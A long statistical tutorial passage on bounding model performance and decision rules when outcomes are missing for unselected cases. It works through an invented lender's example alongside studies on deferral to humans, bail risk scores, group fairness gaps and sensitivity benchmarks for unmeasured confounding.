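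| Bounds on treatment effects (Oprescu and colleagues) | The average effect among people with the same traits | Average error close to the oracle's |
| Conformal interval, first version (Jin and colleagues, Yin and colleagues) | One new person's outcome | Chosen coverage, such as 90%, averaged over people and datasets |
| Conformal interval, second version (Jin and colleagues) | One new person's outcome | Chosen coverage for the dataset at hand, with a chosen confidence |

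Every guarantee in the table assumes that the limit on confounding is correct.

Jin and colleagues also report a Γ-value for each person, the smallest amount of confounding at which the interval for that person's treatment effect includes zero. In data on a programme meant to change students' mindsets, 7.2% of students had a Γ-value above 2. If confounding is at most 2, the method limits the chance of wrongly declaring a benefit for a randomly chosen student to 10%. Because 7.2% is below that limit, all of those declarations could be wrong without violating the guarantee. Jin and colleagues note that claims about a selected group of students need a further calculation.

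### The max-min rule

To choose between funding and rejecting, the lender needs payoffs. Rambachan and colleagues scale them so that the sizes of the four payoffs add up to one, and allow them to vary with traits such as the size of the loan. Suppose the lender uses these:

| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| Reject | −0.10 | +0.15 |

If the true risk is μ, the average payoff is 0.25 − 0.75μ from funding and 0.25μ − 0.10 from rejecting. The two are equal at μ = 0.35. If funded and unfunded applicants in stratum B would default equally often, the risk is 0.30. The average payoff is then 0.025 from funding and −0.025 from rejecting, so the lender should fund.

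Because the risk can be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.48, each option's payoff is also a range. Under the max-min rule, the lender chooses the option whose lowest payoff is highest. Funding has its lowest payoff when the risk is 0.48, at 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.48 = −0.110. Rejecting has its lowest payoff when the risk is 0.21, because the lender then turns away more good applicants, at 0.25 × 0.21 − 0.10 = −0.048. The lender therefore rejects everyone in stratum B.

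The rule reduces to a threshold. The lender funds an applicant if

0.75 × μU(x) + 0.25 × μL(x) ≤ 0.35.

In general, the weight on μU(x) is the sum of the absolute values of the two funding payoffs, and the weight on μL(x) is the same sum for the two rejection payoffs. The threshold is the sum of the absolute values of the two payoffs for applicants who would repay. The left-hand side is 0.11 in stratum A, where the lender funds, and 0.41 in stratum B, where it rejects.

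The lender must use estimates of μL(x) and μU(x). Rambachan and colleagues define regret as the worst-case payoff of the rule with the true limits minus that of the rule with the estimates. The two rules make different decisions only if the error in the left-hand side is at least as large as the distance between its true value and the threshold. A wrong decision lowers the worst-case payoff by exactly that distance, so the average regret cannot exceed the average size of the error.

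For example, suppose the lender estimates the upper limit in B as 0.38 instead of 0.48. The left-hand side becomes 0.3375 instead of 0.4125, an error of 0.075. This is below the threshold of 0.35, so the lender funds everyone in B. The cost is 0.0625 per applicant in B, the gap between the true value and the threshold.

Rambachan and colleagues conclude from this argument that the squared regret is at most twice the sum of the mean squared errors of the estimated upper and lower limits. (The stated result omits the squares on the errors, but the proof includes them.) Regret therefore goes to zero if the estimated limits converge to the true ones. Zero regret means only that the lender is following the max-min rule correctly. If the true risk in B is 0.30, the correct max-min decision still costs 0.05 per applicant.

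### Is max-min too cautious?

Max-min compares options only by their worst cases. If the lender knew nothing about a group's risk, its worst-case payoff would be −0.50 from funding and −0.10 from rejecting, so it would reject the whole group. It would then never observe the outcomes that could show the decision was wrong.

Under minimax regret, the lender instead chooses the option with the smaller worst-case loss relative to the other. In stratum B, funding could be worse than rejecting by up to 0.13, if the risk is 0.48. Rejecting could be worse than funding by up to 0.14, if the risk is 0.21. The lender should therefore fund, though the margin is small. With two options and payoffs that change linearly with risk, this is the same as funding when the midpoint of the risk range, here 0.345, is below the break-even risk of 0.35.

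Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules*, use this kind of criterion to choose among two or more treatments with bounds from an instrument. They define a treatment's worst-case loss as the highest possible average outcome among the alternatives minus the treatment's own lowest possible average outcome, and look for the rule that minimises the average of this loss. Since the loss jumps when the chosen treatment changes, they replace it with a smooth approximation that standard optimisation methods can handle. They also prove that a rule's worst-case loss differs from its actual loss by at most the combined width of the bounds, so the two are closer when a stronger instrument narrows the bounds.

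The lender's own instrument was the random assignment of applications to two loan officers. The table applies both criteria to each source of evidence about stratum B.

| Evidence about stratum B | Range for the true risk | Max-min | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 to 0.72 | Reject | Reject |
| p0 between half and twice μ1 | 0.21 to 0.48 | Reject | Fund |
| Two loan officers | 0.22 to 0.52 | Reject | Reject |
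| Card defaults | 0.18 to 0.36 | Fund | Fund |
| Card defaults and loan officers | 0.22 to 0.36 | Fund | Fund |

The two criteria disagree in only one row, and in this example the choice of evidence matters more than the choice between them.

A lender may also care about improving on a baseline, such as its current policy, rather than the payoff itself. In stratum B, switching from rejecting everyone to funding everyone changes the payoff by between −0.13 and +0.14. Switching the other way changes it by between −0.14 and +0.13. Neither switch is certain to help, so a lender that requires a guaranteed improvement keeps its current policy. Two lenders with the same data and payoffs could therefore treat the same applicants in opposite ways if they started with different policies.

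### Leaving some decisions to people

A lender can also choose not to automate a decision when the range includes the break-even risk. Oprescu and colleagues tested a similar rule on partly simulated data about an infant health programme, after hiding one trait from the models. Their system recommended an option only if the bounds on the treatment effect excluded zero, and otherwise deferred to an expert. They measured errors only among the cases the system decided, so the test does not show whether the expert would have done better on the rest.

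Under this rule, the lender would fund stratum A and refer stratum B to loan officers in every row of the table. Whether that helps depends on how well the officers decide, and their past decisions give some evidence. They funded 160 applicants in B, of whom 30% defaulted, and rejected 240 whose risk is between 0.15 and 0.60.

| Policy for stratum B | Lowest average payoff | Highest average payoff |
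|---|---|---|
| Fund everyone | −0.110 | 0.093 |
| Reject everyone | −0.048 | 0.020 |
| Let the loan officers decide as before | −0.028 | 0.040 |

Letting the officers decide yields 0.02 more per applicant than rejecting everyone, whatever the unfunded applicants would have done. This is because the two policies differ only for the 160 people the officers funded, whose default rate is known. Letting the officers decide is also best by minimax regret, with a maximum regret of 0.12, compared with 0.14 for rejecting everyone and 0.15 for funding everyone. These figures leave out the cost of the officers' time, which would cancel the advantage over rejecting everyone if it reached 0.02 per application.

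Gao and Yin (2025) learn which cases to send to people and how an algorithm should decide the rest (*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*). They assume the marginal sensitivity model and choose the combination of the two with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline. In their experiments the baseline was to treat no one, but they also recommend checking that the combination improves on people deciding alone.

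In one of their examples, two equally common kinds of people look the same in the records. The first kind gains 2 if treated and nothing if untreated, while the second gains nothing if treated and 1 if untreated. Human decision makers can partly tell them apart and choose correctly 80% of the time, for an average gain of 1.2. The treated people in the data gained 1.6 on average, so an algorithm that assumes no unobserved confounding would treat everyone, for an actual average gain of only 1. With the sensitivity limit set to its correct value of 4, the worst-case average gain from treating everyone is also 1, which is below 1.2, so the method leaves these cases to people.

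Gao and Yin also tested their method on data from home-equity credit applications, with three simulated loan officers, one of whom often had information that was not in the file. The method did best with the correct limit for each officer. Too loose a limit reduced the gains but did not eliminate them. In a separate simulation with a range of limits, a cautious algorithm working alone almost never did better than the human decision makers. The officers' private knowledge in the lending experiment came from a formula that matched the method's assumption, so the results do not show how often real officers have useful private information.

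Rejected applications in that experiment had the same average payoff whether or not the applicant was creditworthy. A lender with such payoffs could calculate its officers' past performance exactly. The invented lender also counts the creditworthy applicants it turned away, so it can only bound its officers' performance.

Much other work on deferral assumes more complete data. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes labelled training cases with recorded expert decisions, and notes that missing labels or changes in how experts behave would need a further model. If the lender sent the loan officers only stratum B, they would see a different mix of applicants and might well become stricter or more lenient.

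Deferral also determines which outcomes the lender sees next. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system in which a language model either answers a case or passes it to human experts with limited capacity, and the system gets feedback only on the cases it passes on. Funding everyone in stratum A would reveal the default rate among applicants whom officers used to decline. Rejecting everyone in B would produce no new outcomes, while referring them to officers would still produce outcomes for those the officers fund.

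## Comparing groups and decision policies

A lender usually wants to know whether a new model beats the old one, whether a fixed rule would beat its loan officers, or whether a model works as well for younger applicants as for older ones. Bounding the two figures separately and subtracting often gives a range that is far too wide, because the same unfunded applicant can be counted as repaying in one figure and defaulting in the other. Bounding the difference directly avoids this by giving each applicant a single outcome.

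### Two models

When a performance measure averages over all cases, the same method can bound the difference between two models' performance. That difference is also an average over all cases, and its β1(x) is the difference between the models' β1(x), so the sign rule still applies.

The lender's newer model scores the two halves of stratum B, B1 and B2, at 0.20 and 0.40, while the original scores both at 0.30. Both models give stratum A the same score, so A doesn't affect the comparison. In B1, β1 for squared error is 0.6 under the new model and 0.4 under the original, a difference of +0.2. In B2 the difference is −0.2. The new model therefore compares worst with the original if unfunded applicants in B1 were riskier than they seemed and those in B2 were safer. With p0 between half and twice μ1, the new model's squared error is between 0.016 lower and 0.006 higher than the original's. Subtracting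 the two models' separate bounds would give a wider range, from 0.059 lower to 0.049 higher.

### A rule against past decisions

Past decisions are harder to compare with a rule because they depended on things nobody recorded, so no function of x reproduces them. Guerdan and colleagues solve this by sorting cases by what each policy decided. Suppose the lender considers funding everyone in stratum A and rejecting everyone in B. A decision is correct if it funds someone who would repay or rejects someone who would default.

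| Rule | Loan officers | Applicants | Correct decisions gained by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | Funded | 480 in A | 0 |
| Fund | Rejected | 120 in A | 120 − 240 × p0 in A |
| Reject | Funded | 160 in B | 48 − 112 = −64 |
| Reject | Rejected | 240 in B | 0 |

We don't know how the 240 applicants in the last row would have behaved, but both policies make the same decision about each of them, so they don't affect the difference in accuracy. The rule's accuracy minus the officers' is 0.056 − 0.24 × p0, where p0 is the unselected risk in A. If p0 is between 0.05 and 0.20, the rule is more accurate by 0.008 to 0.044.

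Bounded separately, the rule's accuracy lies between 0.612 and 0.738 and the officers' between 0.586 and 0.712. The rule's accuracy minus the officers' therefore lies between −0.100 and 0.152, which does not settle which policy is more accurate. To get the lower end, one must assume that 36 of the 240 applicants would have defaulted when calculating the rule's accuracy, but 144 when calculating the officers'.

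The table also shows that the whole advantage comes from stratum A. Rejecting the 160 people whom officers funded in B lowers accuracy by 0.064, a figure known exactly because their repayment is on record. A policy that funded everyone in A and left B to the officers would be more accurate than past decisions by 0.072 to 0.108.

In general, the bounds on the difference in accuracy between the rule and past decisions have a width of twice the share of cases that the rule would newly select, multiplied by the gap between the upper and lower bounds on those cases' risk. A policy that only adds rejections to past decisions selects no new cases, so the comparison is exact.

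### Other measures

The next table gives the rule's performance minus the officers', treating rejection as the flag. Average payoff uses the lender's payoffs from the previous section for funding and rejecting.

| Measure | Difference bounded directly | Separate bounds subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.008 to 0.044 | −0.100 to 0.152 |
| True positive rate (share of defaulters rejected) | 0.091 to 0.304 | −0.098 to 0.476 |
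| False positive rate (share of repayers rejected) | −0.003 to 0.022 | −0.093 to 0.114 |
| Default rate among rejected applicants | 0.013 to 0.093 | −0.257 to 0.363 |
| Default rate among funded applicants | −0.060 to −0.030 | −0.060 to −0.030 |
| Average payoff | 0.010 to 0.028 | −0.017 to 0.055 |

The cancellation is only partial for the true positive rate. Defaulters whom both policies reject drop out of the numerator of the difference but still count in the denominator, which is the number of defaulters among all applicants.

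Bounding the difference between the two policies directly does not tighten the comparison of default rates among funded applicants. The officers' rate is known exactly, since 96 of their 640 borrowers defaulted (15%). Only the rule's rate is uncertain, so there is no shared uncertainty to cancel. Guerdan and colleagues call this rate precision, or positive predictive value, because they treat selection as the positive decision. Earlier sections defined precision as the default rate among flagged applicants, and bounding the difference directly tightens that comparison a great deal because both policies reject the same 240 people.

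Guerdan and colleagues prove a minimum for how much the direct method narrows the interval. This minimum depends on α, the width of the range for the share of all cases that both policies reject and that would have the outcome. Here α is 0.24 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.108. For accuracy, the direct interval is narrower by at least 2α = 0.216, and in this example by exactly that much. For the true positive rate, the minimum also depends on how many cases with the outcome both policies select. Here the minimum is 0.149, and the actual reduction is 0.361.

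The theorem also covers general payoffs, but its published formula for them seems to be wrong. It multiplies 2α by the sum of the two payoffs from rejecting an applicant, one for each outcome, when it should use the difference between them. If the two payoffs were equal, the missing outcomes of rejected applicants would not affect the payoff, so this term should be zero. For accuracy, the payoffs are 1 and 0, so the sum equals the difference.

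### Simulations and a health-care application

In simulations with 20,000 cases, Guerdan and colleagues compared direct and separate bounds under a marginal sensitivity model and with an instrument. The direct intervals were narrower for every measure except precision. They showed a difference in true positive rates for Λ up to 2.3, while the separate bounds no longer did at 1.4. The results are similar for the lender's rule. If p0 can be anywhere from μ1/Γ to Γμ1, the direct comparison favours the rule until Γ reaches 2.33, and the separate bounds only until about 1.2.

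In small samples, the separate intervals contained the true difference more often than the narrower direct intervals, because their extra width compensated for errors in the estimated endpoints. The direct intervals missed the true difference when the simulated confounding exceeded the assumed limit. They were also wrong when the instrument affected the outcome directly, whereas a weak instrument only widened them.

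Guerdan and colleagues also applied the method to their records from the programme that offers extra care to high-risk patients. They compared the existing policy, in which doctors made enrolment decisions informed by an algorithm's risk score, with enrolling patients by predicted cost alone. The roughly 48,000 records are synthetic but preserve the averages and covariances of real ones. Only about 1% of those patients had been enrolled, which would have made the intervals uninformative, so the researchers kept all 452 enrolled patients and sampled 2,000 others, raising the enrolment rate to 18%. They assumed Λ = 1.2.

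Under these assumptions, the cost-based policy had a lower negative predictive value, meaning that a smaller share of the patients it turned away could safely be turned away. The direct interval excluded zero for every subgroup except White patients under 65, while the separate bounds excluded zero only for patients aged 65 and over. The cost-based policy also had a higher expected cost when missing a sick patient was ten times as costly as enrolling a healthy one. Guerdan and colleagues do not present these results as an evaluation of the real programme. The sampling changed the population, and a limit of 1.2 allows doctors very little private knowledge.

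### Estimating the difference

To estimate the lender's lower bound of 0.008, we need the largest possible share of applicants who are newly funded and would default. We set t(x) = 1 if the rule funds applicants with traits x and 0 otherwise. This largest share is Γ × E[t(X)π0(X)μ1(X)], with Γ = 2.

The debiased formula that Guerdan and colleagues print for this quantity averages to Γ × E[t(X)π1(X)μ1(X)], which uses the selected share where it should use the unselected share. For the lender, it would give 96 defaulters per 1,000 applicants instead of the correct 24. This error does not affect their main procedure, which plugs fitted functions into the bounds without a correction.

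The correct version follows from the influence function that Rambachan and colleagues give for E[π0(X)μ1(X)]. Multiplying it by Γ and t(x) gives these corrected values:

- selected case: Γ × t(x) × (π0(x) ÷ π1(x)) × (Y − μ1(x))
- unselected case: Γ × t(x) × μ1(x)

The remaining error is again a product of the errors in π̂1 and μ̂1. To get the accuracy comparison, we subtract twice the corrected value from the known part of each case's contribution. The known part is 1 for a newly funded applicant. For an applicant the officers funded but the rule rejects, it is 1 after a default and −1 after repayment.

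| Applicants | Number | Contribution to lower bound | Contribution to upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, funded, defaulted | 48 | −0.90 | −0.225 |
| A, funded, repaid | 432 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| A, unfunded | 120 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B, funded, defaulted | 48 | 1 | 1 |
| B, funded, repaid | 112 | −1 | −1 |
| B, unfunded | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.008 | 0.044 |

Both bounds have a standard error of about 0.016, so the 95% interval for the true difference runs from −0.018 to 0.070. Cancelling shared outcomes removes uncertainty about confounding but not sampling error. A sample of 1,000 applications is too small to show that the rule is better. With the same proportions, the lender would need about 10,400 applications.

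### Randomising the advice

The comparison so far requires a limit on p0. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoid the need for one by running an experiment. People make every decision, but whether they see an algorithm's recommendation is random. The study compares decisions made with the recommendation to those made without it.

Suppose the lender runs such a trial with 1,000 applications in each arm.

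| | Officers alone | Officers with the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 640 | 600 |
| Funded and defaulted | 96 | 70 |
| Funded and repaid | 544 | 530 |

Officers with advice fund 26 fewer defaulters than officers without it. The data do not show how many applicants who would have repaid were rejected in either arm, but random assignment makes the total number of such applicants the same in both arms, apart from chance. If officers with advice fund 14 fewer of them, they also reject 14 more. The advice therefore prevents 26 mistakes and causes 14, which lowers the error rate by 0.012, even though the error rate of each arm is unknown.

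Funding a defaulter and rejecting a good applicant may not be equally bad. If the second mistake is ℓ times as bad as the first, the advice changes the total loss in proportion to −26 + 14ℓ, so it helps when ℓ is below about 1.9. Ben-Michael and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test that finds the values of ℓ for which the data rule out one of the two systems being better.

The improvement can be estimated by scoring each funded defaulter as 1, each funded repayer as −ℓ and everyone else as 0, then taking the difference between the arms' average scores. In this trial, with ℓ = 1, the standard error would be 0.029, more than twice the estimated improvement. D'Amour shows that the same difference can be computed from the changes in the share of applicants who were funded and the share who were funded and defaulted.

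The result places no restriction on what officers know or how they use it, but it requires that the advice affect applicants only through the decision. This requirement could fail if an officer told an applicant about a poor score and that changed how the applicant repaid. The advice on one application must also not influence the decision on another.

### Judges, a risk score and the score alone

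Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the design to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a person without a deposit. In a random set of cases, the judges saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score built from age and nine factors about criminal history. A decision counted as correct if it gave a signature bond to someone who would behave well when released on one, or cash bail to someone who would not.

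Judges who did not see the recommendation agreed with it in 659 of 943 cases (70%), while judges who saw it agreed in 716 of 948 (76%). The recommendation therefore had some influence, but it did not significantly improve the judges' classifications.

This definition of a correct decision considers only what a person would do on a signature bond. Someone who would commit a crime under either decision counts as correctly assigned cash bail, even though bail would not prevent the crime. Judging whether bail helps would need stronger assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions.

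The trial had no arm in which the PSA decided alone, so its data can only bound that comparison. As in the lending example, the uncertainty comes from people the algorithm would release but the judge did not. D'Amour shows that with ℓ = 1 the width of the bounds from one arm is twice the share of such people. In the arm where judges had no advice, these people made up 89 of 943 cases, so the width is 0.19. The corresponding range for the lender's rule is −0.184 to 0.056 with no limit on p0.

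Using both arms narrows the bounds, because random advice is in effect an instrument, like the random assignment of applications to loan officers. Among the people the algorithm would release, the share who would misbehave is at least the higher of the shares who misbehaved in the two arms. The same holds for good behaviour, and the two lower bounds can come from different arms.

The bounds were narrow enough to show that the PSA alone made more errors than judges, with or without advice, in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. The main reason was that it recommended cash bail more often for people who would have behaved well. Unaided judges had released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, so their behaviour was on record. A large language model used in place of the judges also did worse than they did.

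An institution can use Guerdan and colleagues' method before changing anything, because the method requires only past records, but the institution must justify the limit it assumes on confounding. A randomised trial requires no such limit, but the institution has to run the trial, which gives an exact answer only when comparing people with the advice to people without it.

### Gaps between groups

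Analysts also compare one model's performance across groups, such as races, sexes or income bands. Equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well. Rambachan and colleagues derive bounds on the differences in performance between groups and compare the performance of the Australian bank's credit score across income groups.

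The assumption about the missing outcomes determines whether separate group bounds can simply be subtracted. Suppose the invented lender has 500 younger applicants, with 200 in stratum A and 300 in B, and 500 older applicants, with 400 in A and 100 in B. Within each stratum, officers funded both groups at the same rate, and funded applicants in both groups defaulted at the same rate.

With p0 between half and twice μ1, the original model flags between 72% and 89% of younger defaulters and between 30% and 57% of older ones, so the gap between the groups is between 0.153 and 0.585. This range is sharp if group membership is among the traits x, because the limits then apply to each group separately. Unfunded younger applicants in B can be as risky as the limits allow while unfunded older applicants in B are as safe as allowed, so each end of the range can occur under a single set of assumed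 risks for all applicants.

If the lender also assumes that unfunded younger and older applicants in the same stratum would default equally often, subtracting the two groups' separate bounds gives too wide a range for the gap. Both groups' rates are highest when risk is high in B and low in A, so the rates rise and fall together. Under this assumption, the gap lies between 0.317 and 0.420.

As a third option, the analyst can leave group membership out of x. A limit on p0(x) then restricts only the average over both groups, not how the defaults divide between them. Of the 240 unfunded applicants in B, 60 are older, and all 60 could default without violating the limit. The next table compares the three assumptions, with gaps measured as younger minus older.

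| Where p0 is between half and twice μ1 | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| In each stratum, with equal risk for both groups | 0.317 to 0.420 | 0.027 to 0.080 |
| In each group within each stratum | 0.153 to 0.585 | −0.004 to 0.111 |
| In each stratum, averaged over the groups | −0.219 to 0.742 | −0.061 to 0.179 |

All three rows use the same data and multiples. An analyst who needs to compare groups should usually include group membership in x, even if the model may not use it as an input.

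Bounds can also be tighter for groups with higher selection rates. Officers funded 56% of younger applicants and 72% of older ones, and the bounds on squared error are 0.074 wide for the younger group and 0.041 wide for the older. Guerdan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where a subgroup with 8% of the population and a 65% selection rate had tighter bounds than the whole population, which had a 50% selection rate.

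### The best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness

A gap between groups does not show whether the lender could do better. Liu and colleagues, in a draft dated October 2026, ask whether another algorithm using the same traits would be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better on at least one of these measures. As before, accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and unfairness by the gap between the groups' rates of receiving a decision. The fairness–accuracy frontier is the set of results that no such algorithm can improve on in this sense.

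Under US employment discrimination law, an employer may defend a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group as job-related and necessary for the business. The procedure is still unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. According to Liu and colleagues, missing outcomes can lead to wrong conclusions about whether such an alternative exists, and the technical documentation required by the EU's AI Act could omit the most important alternatives.

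With no limit on p0, the missing outcomes could follow any pattern. Comparing an existing algorithm with an alternative requires checking only one, in which every missing outcome makes the existing algorithm's decision correct. Under this pattern, the missing outcomes count equally for both algorithms when their decisions match and against the alternative when they differ, so an alternative that still performs better would do so under any other pattern.

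Suppose a subsidised credit scheme funds everyone in stratum B and nobody in A. It funds 60% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. Funding everyone instead would remove the gap and change decisions only in A. Of the 500 younger applicants, 200 are in A. Past officers funded 144 of these who repaid and 16 who defaulted, and the other 40 have no recorded outcome. Even if all 40 would have defaulted, funding all 200 corrects 144 decisions and makes 56 wrong. The error rate therefore falls by at least 88/500 = 0.176 among younger applicants and, by the same calculation, by at least 0.352 among older ones. The scheme is therefore not on the frontier, whatever the missing outcomes are.

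Now suppose the lender rejects everyone. Funding stratum A would again make decisions more accurate for both groups, by at least the same amounts. But it would fund 40% of younger applicants and 80% of older ones, whereas rejecting everyone treats the groups identically. Funding stratum A is therefore more accurate but less fair, so it does not rule out the existing policy. Funding the same share of each stratum would fund both groups at the same rate but could make decisions less accurate for younger applicants.

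Liu and colleagues prove that whenever the existing algorithm fails the check, a single alternative improves accuracy for both groups without worsening fairness, under every pattern of missing outcomes. Their method also maximizes the smaller of the two groups' guaranteed improvements. It searches over only two numbers and produces an algorithm that does not use group membership. The proof assumes that both outcomes appear among selected cases of every kind and that few cases lie close to a tie between the two decisions. Two strata do not meet the second condition, but the arithmetic above holds without it.

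They also characterise every combination of accuracy and fairness that lies on the frontier under at least one pattern of missing outcomes, up to points that can be approached but not reached. Different points may need different patterns, so the full collection is not itself a possible frontier, just as the upper ROC curve built one threshold at a time did not correspond to any single confounding function.

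These results assume unlimited data. For finite samples, Liu and colleagues have derived confidence sets for the frontier and a test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, but only by assuming that selection depends on recorded traits alone. They are still developing an inference procedure for unrestricted selection.

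## Choosing the limit and reporting the result

The lender has mostly assumed that p0, the default rate among unfunded applicants, lies between half and twice μ1, the rate among funded applicants with the same traits. The lender cannot confirm these multiples from its data, but it can calculate how much confounding each of its conclusions can withstand, then look for evidence on whether the actual amount is smaller.

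### Breakdown values

The breakdown value of a conclusion is the smallest amount of confounding at which the conclusion no longer follows. Suppose the lender wants to claim that its model's squared error is below 0.15. It assumes that unfunded applicants default at least as often as funded ones with the same traits, and at most Γ times as often. The highest true risk is then 0.08 + 0.02Γ in stratum A and 0.12 + 0.18Γ in stratum B, so

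highest squared error = 0.0996 + 0.0384Γ.

This is 0.138 at Γ = 1 and reaches 0.15 at Γ = 1.31. At that point, 13% of unfunded applicants in A and 39% in B would default. That is only 26 more defaulters among 360 people than if funded and unfunded applicants defaulted equally often. The loan officers would have funded 34% of would-be defaulters in B and 43% of would-be repayers. Officers who interview applicants could easily be that perceptive, so the claim is fragile.

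Other claims about the same model, under the same assumption, tolerate much more.

| Claim | Value at Γ = 1 | Breakdown value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error is below 0.15 | 0.138 | 1.31 |
| Accuracy is above 0.65 | 0.660 | 1.83 |
| True positive rate is above 0.60 | 0.667 | 2.67 |
| Squared error is lower than if everyone scored 0.18 | lower by 0.010 | 6.00 |

The last claim is the most robust because extra defaults in stratum B raise the constant score's error more than the model's, and extra defaults in stratum A come from only 120 people.

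A single Γ also doesn't show where confounding would have to occur to overturn the claim that squared error is below 0.15. If funded and unfunded applicants in B defaulted equally often, the claim would hold until the multiple in A reached 2.25. If they defaulted equally often in A, the claim would fail once the multiple in B reached 1.42. The lender should therefore look for evidence about B first.

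These values ignore sampling error. With 1,000 applicants, a one-sided 95% upper limit on the squared error is 0.153 at Γ = 1, so the data do not establish the claim even without confounding. With 10,000 applicants in the same proportions, the data would establish the claim for Γ up to 1.18.

### Benchmarking against a recorded trait

To judge whether 1.31 is a lot of confounding, analysts often leave out a trait they measured and calculate how much confounding this creates. They call this benchmarking or calibration.

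The lender's file records one trait, the stratum. If the file omitted it, and funded and unfunded applicants in the same stratum defaulted at the same rate, 23.3% of unfunded applicants would default, compared with 15% of funded ones, a ratio of 1.56. An unrecorded factor that mattered as much as the stratum would therefore be enough to overturn the claim.

The benchmark depends on what the lender measures. Without the stratum, the odds of funding are 640/360 = 1.78. With it, they are 4 in A and 0.67 in B, so knowing the stratum changes the odds by a factor of up to 2.67. Knowing the outcome instead changes them by a smaller factor, even though the hidden trait is the same, because an applicant's outcome only partly reveals their stratum. A lender that set its limit Λ to 2.67 would get valid bounds, but they would be wider than this trait requires.

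In *Calibrated sensitivity models*, McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) list three choices behind any benchmark: how to measure confounding, which traits to hide, and whether to report the largest or the average result. They propose building the benchmark into the assumption, so that unmeasured confounding is at most some multiple of measured confounding. If the lender measures both by the log of the ratio of default rates, its claim fails when unrecorded factors matter 0.62 times as much as the stratum.

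The benchmark is itself an estimate. A 95% interval for the lender's 1.56 runs from about 1.35 to 1.79, which gives the multiple, estimated at 0.62, a range of 0.47 to 0.91. McClean and colleagues show that accounting for this uncertainty can make a conclusion look more or less robust.

### Objections to benchmarking

The main objection to benchmarks is that an unrecorded factor need not resemble any recorded one. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmarks do not bound the real confounder unless the analyst assumes that recorded and unrecorded factors are interchangeable in a strong sense. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025), an analyst using the marginal sensitivity model must assume that omitting the unrecorded factor causes the same worst-case error for an individual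 as omitting the recorded one. With many traits, that worst case may come from a single unusual applicant and is hard to estimate.

Hiding one trait at a time can also give a falsely reassuring answer. Suppose the lender's file contained both a credit score and a bureau rating, and each alone was enough to identify the stratum. Hiding only one would change nothing, so the benchmark would be 1, but hiding both would give 1.56. McClean and colleagues therefore recommend considering groups of similar traits. For analysts who don't know which traits to hide, *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) suggests averaging the confounding over all sets of one trait, then all sets of two, and so on, and reporting the largest number of hidden traits that the conclusion can withstand.

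A trait can also strongly affect selection without affecting the outcome. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) therefore calculates three benchmarks for each trait. Two measure how much the trait improves predictions of the outcome and of selection. The third measures whether its effects on the two are correlated. A trait that loan officers reward but that is unrelated to repayment would score high on the selection benchmark but create no confounding.

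Some analysts assume that unrecorded factors matter as much as everything they recorded. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2025), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, test this idea for linear regression. They suppose that half of a complete list of relevant factors is chosen at random to be recorded. Recorded and unrecorded factors should then matter about equally, so a good measure of their relative importance should approach 1 as the list grows longer. The measure economists use most, from a 2019 paper by Emily Oster, can instead approach any number. Three alternatives do approach 1, and two of them also move in the expected direction when random selection leaves more factors unrecorded.

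Lenders collect information because it predicts default, so a lender's file probably contains more of the important traits than a random half of the relevant traits would. Officers, however, see things that a form cannot capture, and neither consideration gives a numerical value for the limit.

An analyst can also abuse benchmarks by comparing the limit with a weak trait, without disclosing that the trait is weak, to make the limit look generous. The lender can reduce this risk by reporting the benchmark for every trait and for the groups that officers consider most important. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) argues that benchmarking is still useful when experts know which traits matter most, although the missing factor may not be similar to those traits.

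### Evidence from other records

The best evidence depends on what the lender knows about the missing factor. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2023), by a working group of the American Statistical Association, distinguishes five situations. The examples here come from the lender's case.

| What is known about the factor | Example | Possible evidence |
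|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A factor nobody has thought of | Random funding |
| Something, but it is unmeasured | An officer's impression in the interview | Expert judgement |
| Its nature, and the file has a related trait | Job insecurity, with the number of recent jobs on file | Hiding the related trait |
| Its nature, and another database covers it | Debts to other lenders | Credit bureau records |
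| Its value for some cases | Interview notes that one branch kept | Analysis of that branch |

Suppose the branch with interview notes finds that, in stratum A, officers noted a problem for 20% of unfunded applicants and 10% of funded ones. Among funded applicants, 38% of those with a noted problem defaulted, compared with 7% of the others. If the notes captured everything the officers knew, the unfunded default rate would be 0.2 × 0.38 + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.13, or 1.3 times the funded rate of 0.10. The ratio is only 1.3, even though a noted problem multiplies the risk of default by more than five, because most unfunded applicants don't have one.

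The E-value, which Ding and colleagues review, is the least strength that an unrecorded factor would need to account for a ratio R. Strength is measured by two ratios, which are assumed to be equal: how many times more common the factor is in one group than in the other, and how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. The formula is R + √(R(R − 1)), which gives 1.95 for the breakdown value of 1.31. A factor this weak is enough only if every unfunded applicant has it, so a more typical factor would have to be stronger, as in the branch example.

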